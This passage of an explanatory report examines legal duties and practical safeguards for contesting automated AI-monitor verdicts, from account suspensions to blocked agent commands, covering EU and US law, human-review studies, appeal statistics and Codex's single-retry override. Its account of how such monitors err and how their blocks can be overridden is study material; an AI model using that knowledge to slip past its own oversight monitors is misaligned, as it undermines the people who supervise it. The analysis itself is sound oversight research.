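The word "primarily" may also cause disputes. An employer could claim that a score was only one factor among several, so no corroboration was necessary. That claim would be hard to believe if the employer had no other evidence before the monitor flagged the employee.

### A chance to challenge the verdict

People can do little with the reasons for a decision if they have no way to respond. The GDPR therefore entitles them to express their view and contest an automated decision where the company relied on a contract or consent. The UK rules contain similar rights. Neither sets out a detailed appeal procedure.

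The Platform Work Directive requires a platform to give a worker written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect, and to provide a contact person who can discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. When a decision has infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and take steps to prevent similar decisions.

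As the directive is worded, the deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the worker gets a reply to a request for review. The correction is due within two weeks of the decision, but the reply is due within two weeks of the request. A worker who asks for a review on day 10 might not get a reply until day 24, ten days after the correction was due. National laws could fix this by setting an earlier deadline for the reply.

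Some self-employed people don't get these rights to an explanation and review. The directive's Article 11 excludes "business users", a category taken from an earlier EU regulation. The category covers people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online marketplace. The exclusion applies only to that article, so if business users also work through a labour platform, a person must still make any decision to suspend them.

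Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform can't rely on software alone to reject a complaint. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21. The law defines an online platform as a hosting service that spreads users' material to the public, and it exempts most small companies. The two articles probably cover a site where users publish AI-generated videos, but not a private coding account.

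In the United States, people have the strongest appeal rights against the government, because the Constitution forbids it from taking someone's property or liberty without due process. A secure public job can count as property. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged a rating system much like the one in Washington that Vredenburgh discusses. A private company, SAS, estimated how much each teacher had improved students' test results, and the district used the ratings as grounds for ending contracts. SAS kept its equations and code secret.

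The teachers' expert testified that nobody could check a rating without that information. The district also admitted that it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake, because changing one teacher's rating would mean recalculating everyone else's. The judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and let their due-process claim go to trial. He didn't order SAS to reveal its secrets, but reasoned that a public body should stop using a secret score for such serious decisions if it can't give people a fair chance to challenge it.

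The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to use the ratings to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers couldn't verify them. A federal trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Constitutional due process doesn't restrict a private AI company that bans a customer, but it could restrict a public university that dismissed a tenured professor because a monitor had flagged the professor's account.

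The judge was worried that wrong data or faulty code could cause mistakes in individual scores, which a low average error rate wouldn't have ruled out. The teachers needed to know whether the system had calculated their own ratings correctly. The equivalent for a monitor is a stored record that lets an independent expert rerun the calculation behind a verdict.

### Proof that the monitor works

Few of these laws require an operator to show that its monitor is accurate before acting on a verdict. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest, requiring high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and providers to state that level in the instructions. The Act doesn't set a maximum false positive rate. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions, including on equal treatment, at least every two years. A platform could use that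 review to check whether its monitor flags people because of their region, but a threshold could still go unchecked for up to two years.

The Digital Services Act requires companies that moderate content automatically, except very small ones, to publish indicators of their systems' accuracy and possible error rate. A company could satisfy this requirement with a single overall figure, but a suspended user couldn't learn from it how often the monitor wrongly flags people like them.

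Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 deals more directly with whether accuracy can replace reasons, although it concerns evidence in court. Under the existing Rule 702, a judge must check that an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the testimony. Someone who presents an AI system's output without an expert might avoid that check, so Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the output itself.

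Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, sets out a revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

According to the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the party relying on it hasn't shown its method to be reliable. That party can respond by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by proving a low error rate, for example with validation studies. The draft would therefore let tested accuracy stand in for an explanation, much as Durán and Jongsma argue, but it would place the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the verdict.

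Judges would also ask whether anyone had tested the system in conditions like those of the case, whether independent evaluators and the opposing side had access to it, and whether anyone could reproduce the output. For example, suppose a company offered one of auto mode's blocks in court as evidence that an employee's agent had done something dangerous. If the employee's request had been vague, the defence could cite the tests by Ji and colleagues, in which the classifier blocked harmless actions about as often as dangerous ones.

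A "low rate of error" is also ambiguous. A judge who heard only auto mode's published false positive rate of 0.4% could badly overestimate how likely a blocked action is to be dangerous, because most blocks may be wrong when dangerous actions are rare. The draft lets the opposing party challenge the evidence, as the Supreme Court let defendants challenge a drug dog's reliability in *Florida v. Harris*, but that party would have to know that the base rate matters.

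Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. The public could comment on the original version until February 2026, and critics objected to it for different reasons. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice warned the rule might cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that only wealthy parties could afford the experts. In May the committee revised the draft and decided to study it further before recommending any action.

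Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panellists at a meeting on 15 October had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. Rule 702 still applies when an expert relies on a monitor's verdict. Rule 707, if judges adopted it, would govern only what a court may hear, so it wouldn't stop a company from suspending an account because of an unexplained score.

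### Actions and duties compared

The table applies when software made the decision or staff relied mainly on its score. Contracts, consumer law and other national rules may add duties.

| Action | Reasons | Human decision | Appeal | Proof of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn, refuse an agent's command, or pause or end its session | Usually none | Usually none, but people must be able to oversee a high-risk agent from December 2027 | Usually none | Usually none |
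| Suspend an AI account in the EU | Yes, if the effect is significant or the Digital Services Act covers the service | On request after a significant decision under a contract or consent | Yes, on the same condition; also on public online platforms | Published error indicators where the Digital Services Act applies |
| Suspend an AI account in the UK | Information about a significant decision | On request | Yes, if the decision is significant | No specific duty in the 2025 Act |
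| Suspend a platform worker in an EU country that has adopted the directive | In writing, by the day it takes effect, except for business users | Before any restriction or suspension | Written reply within two weeks, except for business users | Evaluation of effects every two years |
| Discipline or dismiss an EU employee using a high-risk system, from December 2027 | Main elements of the decision and the system's role | Trained people able to override the system | Under the GDPR, if software decided alone | Stated level of accuracy |
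| Discipline or dismiss an employee in California, from July 2027 | Notice, and a description of the data on request | A person must corroborate the output | A contact person, but no formal appeal in SB 947 | None in SB 947 |
| Dismiss a US public employee with a protected job | Enough to check the score, on the Houston court's reasoning | No general rule | Yes, under due process | Depends on the challenge |
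| Refuse credit in the US | Specific principal reasons | None in the reason rules | None in the reason rules | None in the reason rules |
| Withdraw a model from all users | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none |

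## Whether human review and appeals correct a monitor's mistakes

Many of these laws rely on people to catch a monitor's mistakes, and so do companies that voluntarily promise human review. Someone can approve an action before it happens, check the verdict soon after software acts on it, or hear an appeal from the person affected. Each has a drawback. A developer who has to approve a command is usually busy with another task. An account holder is already locked out by the time an employee checks the suspension. An appeal can bring in facts missing from the logs, such as a contract to test a client's security, but it helps only the people who appeal.

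### Approving commands by hand

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands when they review commands themselves. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

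The testers did worse the longer they worked. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers seem to have fallen into a habit of approving commands. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it planted the dangerous commands at random points, so part of the drop may come from differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't.

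Adding the human testers' review to auto mode would have stopped almost no additional commands. The testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so blocking every command that either one refused would have stopped 943 instead of 937. The testers tended to miss the same commands as auto mode, catching 5% of those it missed and 15% of those it blocked.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer who might lose a week's work would probably check more carefully. The company also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether their refusals came from judgement or general caution.

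Real users also know what they meant by a request, an advantage the testers lacked. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" knows which branches they meant, while a classifier has to guess. The study didn't test this advantage, because all the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which would be sensible if nearly all the prompts were harmless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People evidently use their judgement when they see a whole plan, although they may reject one just because they want the work done differently.

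Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have kept manual approval on.

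There is a strong case against asking a person about every command, but a much weaker one against asking occasionally, since nobody has shown that people are just as careless when prompts are rare. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after repeated refusals, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Going along with the verdict

The tester study concerns commands waiting for approval. Reviewing a block or a ban is a different job because the reviewer starts with the monitor's verdict. However, the reviewer also sees mostly suspicious cases and is not interrupting their own work.

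The main danger for such a reviewer is automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag. A reviewer who confirms a mistaken ban makes an error of commission, while staff who never look at unflagged accounts because the monitor is supposed to catch everything make errors of omission.

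The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If an operator's staff can confirm a ban with one click but must write a page to reverse it, the operator should expect too few reversals.

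*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Deciding first may have helped keep these rates low, since research cited in *Trusting the Tool* has found that it reduces over-reliance on AI.

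Adding a person can also make decisions worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks. Combining them helped where people had outperformed the AI and hurt where the AI had outperformed people. In Anthropic's study, if a block had stood only when the tester also refused the command, 137 commands would have been stopped instead of 937. Testers who knew that a monitor had flagged the command would presumably have refused more.

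Governments have relied on human review of algorithms for years. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict how criminal defendants would behave before trial, with help from a risk score. People who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate their own predictions or the score were. The score also raised their estimates of risk for black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

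*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Green found that most research contradicted the policies' assumption that people can do the oversight expected of them. He argues that these policies do harm because an agency can use the promise of oversight to justify adopting a faulty algorithm, then blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

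Green's evidence doesn't fully apply to monitors. Many government algorithms predict what someone will do, which no reviewer can look up, whereas someone reviewing a ban for requesting malware can read the messages to see whether the user asked for it. But Green's remedy applies well. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before starting. An operator could meet the first requirement by testing its reviewers before relying on them.

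### What a real review needs

Gaube and colleagues say that successful error detection depends on whether an overseer can see the errors, has the skill to recognise them and has an effective way to intervene. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

1. Time. The reviewer needs long enough to read the relevant record, and the operator shouldn't set a target for cases closed per hour that makes reading impossible.
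2. Independent evidence. The reviewer needs the messages, files and commands themselves. The monitor's score or summary can't confirm the monitor's own verdict.
3. Authority to reverse. The reviewer should be able to restore an account without asking the team that built the monitor, and without harming their own career by doing so.
4. Planted errors. The operator should mix in cases with known answers.
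5. Tracked reversal rates. The operator should record how often each reviewer reverses the monitor, and investigate rates that can't be right.

Ideally the reviewer would decide whether anyone broke a rule before learning what the monitor concluded. This is hard to arrange if the reviewer sees only cases that the monitor flagged. The operator can add accounts that the monitor didn't flag, so that the reviewer can't assume that something is wrong. If these make up one case in five, the reading takes a quarter longer.

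An operator can estimate how often a reviewer confirms mistaken flags by planting flagged accounts that it knows to be innocent among the reviewer's cases. If the reviewer confirms the suspension of 20 out of 50 such accounts, they wrongly confirm about 40% of mistaken flags, however confident or senior they are. The operator also has to plant guilty accounts, because a reviewer who reversed every verdict would look perfect if all the planted accounts were innocent.

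An operator that knows its monitor's precision can tell from a low reversal rate that reviewers are missing mistakes, without opening any cases. About 25% of the hypothetical monitor's flags were correct, so a perfect reviewer would reverse about 75% of them. If the staff reverse only 5%, they confirm 95 of every 100 flags, and at least 70 of those confirmations must be wrong.

### How many reviewers it takes

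The number of people needed follows from the number of flags:

reviewers on duty = flags per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes of reviewing per person per day

Suppose a monitor flags 600 accounts a day, a proper review takes 12 minutes, and each person can review for six hours a day. The operator needs 20 reviewers on duty each day. To cover all seven days with people who work five, it needs to employ 28, and more to cover holidays and illness.

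With only five reviewers on duty, the operator could give each case 3 minutes instead of 12. Or it could keep the 12 minutes and let a queue build up. Five people can finish 150 reviews a day, so the queue grows by 450 a day, and after a week 3,150 people are waiting. The last of them will wait three weeks. If their accounts are on hold in the meantime, a hold that made sense for an hour will last three weeks.

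An operator can reduce reviewers' workload by raising the monitor's threshold, though the monitor will then miss more, or by refusing individual requests where it would have held the account. It shouldn't keep the number of flags and staff fixed and let the minutes per case shrink, because the company can still say that a person reviews every case even as each review gets less time.

A large AI company would need far more staff to review every ban than to review only appeals. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. At twelve minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 2,100 reviewers on duty every day, while reviewing the 398,000 appeals from the same period would take about 73. The estimate of 2,100 is probably too high, because many of the banned accounts may have been obvious duplicates that staff could check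 in batches. Still, the difference explains why a company would prefer to wait for people to appeal.

### People punished on unexplained outputs

On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American fintech company. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that the notice cited "a high volume of signals associated with your account" but didn't identify them. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, wrote that he had no idea which policy the company had broken. Its staff lost their conversation histories and the tools they had built on Claude, and the company could appeal only through an online form.

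Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after Molina's post about them went viral. It told him it had investigated the appeal and apologised for the inconvenience. Molina described the ban as apparently a false positive. He gave some of the credit for the restoration to the publicity, which a customer without a large following can't count on.

NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the suspension notice, which stated that staff had reviewed the signals before Anthropic revoked access. If so, human review didn't prevent the mistake. Nobody outside the company knows what the reviewer looked at or for how long.

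A fault at OpenAI shows how an appeal process can fail even when the company knows it has made mistakes. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status notices, records that an issue on 5 June left some accounts "incorrectly suspended" and that OpenAI restored them. Nothing in the notices suggests that a monitor's verdict was to blame. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the company was denying appeals without explanation despite a known bug. A reply, apparently from OpenAI support, confirmed that the company had wrongly deactivated some accounts.

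In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user quoted a support message saying that staff couldn't review a final appeal decision again, even if it was made before a broader fix. Under a rule like that, someone locked out by the fault could stay locked out because they had appealed before the fix. Neither thread proves that the person complaining was innocent.

Universities have had similar trouble with software used to identify AI-written text. In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades when it answered yes. ChatGPT cannot reliably identify its own writing. The university later cleared several students, including at least one who had Google Docs timestamps showing when they had written the essay. It said that nobody had failed the class over the accusation. One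 student admitted using ChatGPT during the course.

Australian Catholic University relied on a detector from Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism-detection software. Some accused students had to hand over browsing histories and notes to show that they had done their own work, and one waited about six months to be cleared. The university dismissed about a quarter of its 2024 misconduct referrals after investigating them, and stopped using the detector in March 2025.

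The largest of these failures predates modern AI. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide who had claimed benefits fraudulently. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone, it found that 93% didn't involve fraud. Where staff had played some part, about 44% of the decisions were wrong. The two groups contained different cases, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, but it plainly wasn't enough to correct the system's mistakes. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle claims by people it had wrongly accused.

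### Contesting a verdict that comes without reasons

A person can contest a score only if the operator turns it into a claim about something they did. A useful notice would read something like this: "Between 2 and 4 May, this account sent six requests for code that steals saved browser passwords. Our rules forbid this. The six messages are attached." The account holder could then reply that someone else sent the messages, or that a client had hired them to test its security.

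Some interventions happen without notice, and a person who isn't told that they got a weaker answer has no reason to appeal. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

The person also needs access to the record, including the parts that might help them. If an agent did something harmful overnight, its user may never have seen the command. An operator that deletes the transcript when it closes the account also deletes the evidence the user needs to defend themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated and open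 to challenge afterwards. It finds that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements.

Whoever hears the appeal should judge the case afresh and by a different method. Rerunning the same classifier will mostly repeat the same mistake, and asking a related model may too. A person who reads the record is a better check, as long as they don't start from the earlier decision. Suppose the monitor flags 100 innocent people, a first reviewer wrongly confirms 30 of the flags, and those 30 people are suspended and appeal. A second reviewer who is equally fallible but independent would leave 9 of them suspended, while one who reads the first decision and upholds it 90% of the time would leave 27.

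The operator should bear the burden of proof because it has the logs and made the accusation. Probability also supports this. In the earlier example, 25% of flagged accounts were abusive, and reviewers accepted the evidence against 90% of the abusive accounts and 30% of the innocent ones. If reviewers find no acceptable evidence against an account, the chance that it is abusive falls from 25% to about 4.5%. That is well below the 20% that justified a suspension, so the operator should restore the account.

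This would let some attackers back in, particularly those who hide what they are doing. The operator can reduce that risk by continuing to refuse individual dangerous requests. It is harder to justify keeping the ban on the assumption that the monitor detected something nobody else can find.

When an operator wrongly suspends an account, it should restore access, return the conversation histories and any tools that depended on them, and refund the lost days. It should also remove the case from the training data for future monitors, where it would otherwise count as an example of misuse, and look for other people affected by the same error, including those who never appealed. Gaube and colleagues describe this wider work as systemic oversight, in which developers track a system's results over time and change it where necessary. A company that handles each complaint separately may restore a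 hundred accounts without noticing that the same faulty rule caused every suspension.

### Overriding one refusal in Codex

OpenAI's Codex has a limited form of appeal for individual commands. The user can enter `/approve` to see up to ten recent refusals from the conversation, then choose one and approve it for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action in the same context, so a similar command later needs separate approval.

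The retry still goes through the automated reviewer, but the context now includes the user's approval, which shows that a person saw this particular action and wanted it. That should correct refusals based on doubt about what the user intended. The reviewer can refuse again if OpenAI's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

The same reviewer makes the original decision and decides the appeal, so the appeal isn't an independent second opinion. If the reviewer misread the command the first time, it may do so again. This is reasonable for refusing a command, because the appeal takes seconds and the worst likely outcome is that the user has to find another way. An account holder who had to appeal a suspension to the same monitor that imposed it would have a much stronger complaint.

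The approval is also useful only to the extent that the user pays attention. A user who overrides every refusal without reading it behaves much like the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands, though having to open a list and pick out one action at least slows the user down.

### What appeal figures can't prove

The table uses updates that Anthropic published in February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are approximate because the company rounds its counts.

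| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts in the latest period as in the one before, and overturned about 25 times as many bans. Its detection may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or the mix of banned accounts may have changed. The published totals don't show which of these explains the difference. They also include bans that may have nothing to do with a monitor of what people write, such as bans for opening an account in an unsupported country.

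The last row shows that Anthropic overturned 0.4% of its bans, but more may have been wrong, because some people who were wrongly banned may not have appealed or may have lost their appeals. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, and staff judged every appeal correctly, the error rate would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The real figure could be lower, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, or higher, because reviewers may reject valid appeals.

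Many innocent people don't appeal. Some can't tell what they are accused of doing, and others open an account with a competitor. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and that replies are taking longer than normal.

A made-up company shows how misleading a low reversal rate can be. It bans 10,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. Of the innocent, 5% appeal, which makes 100 people, and so do 3% of the guilty, or 240. The reviewers are in a hurry and accept only one valid appeal in ten, while rejecting all the others. They overturn 10 bans out of 340 appeals, or 2.9%, the same rate as Anthropic's in early 2025. One ban in five was wrong. (Nothing suggests that Anthropic's error rate was anywhere near that. The point is that its reversal rate couldn't rule it out.)

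A change in the reversal rate can still be a useful warning sign. In spring 2020, YouTube sent many of its moderators home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos without human review. It removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%, and YouTube brought moderators back. People still appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, so even the higher success rate didn't show how many videos YouTube had wrongly removed.

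To find out how many bans are wrong, an operator has to check some that nobody appealed. Each quarter, it could pick 400 bans at random, mix in accounts the monitor hadn't flagged, and have staff read the records without knowing which were which. If 40 of the bans were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%. At 12 minutes each, reading the 400 ban records would take one person about 13 working days.
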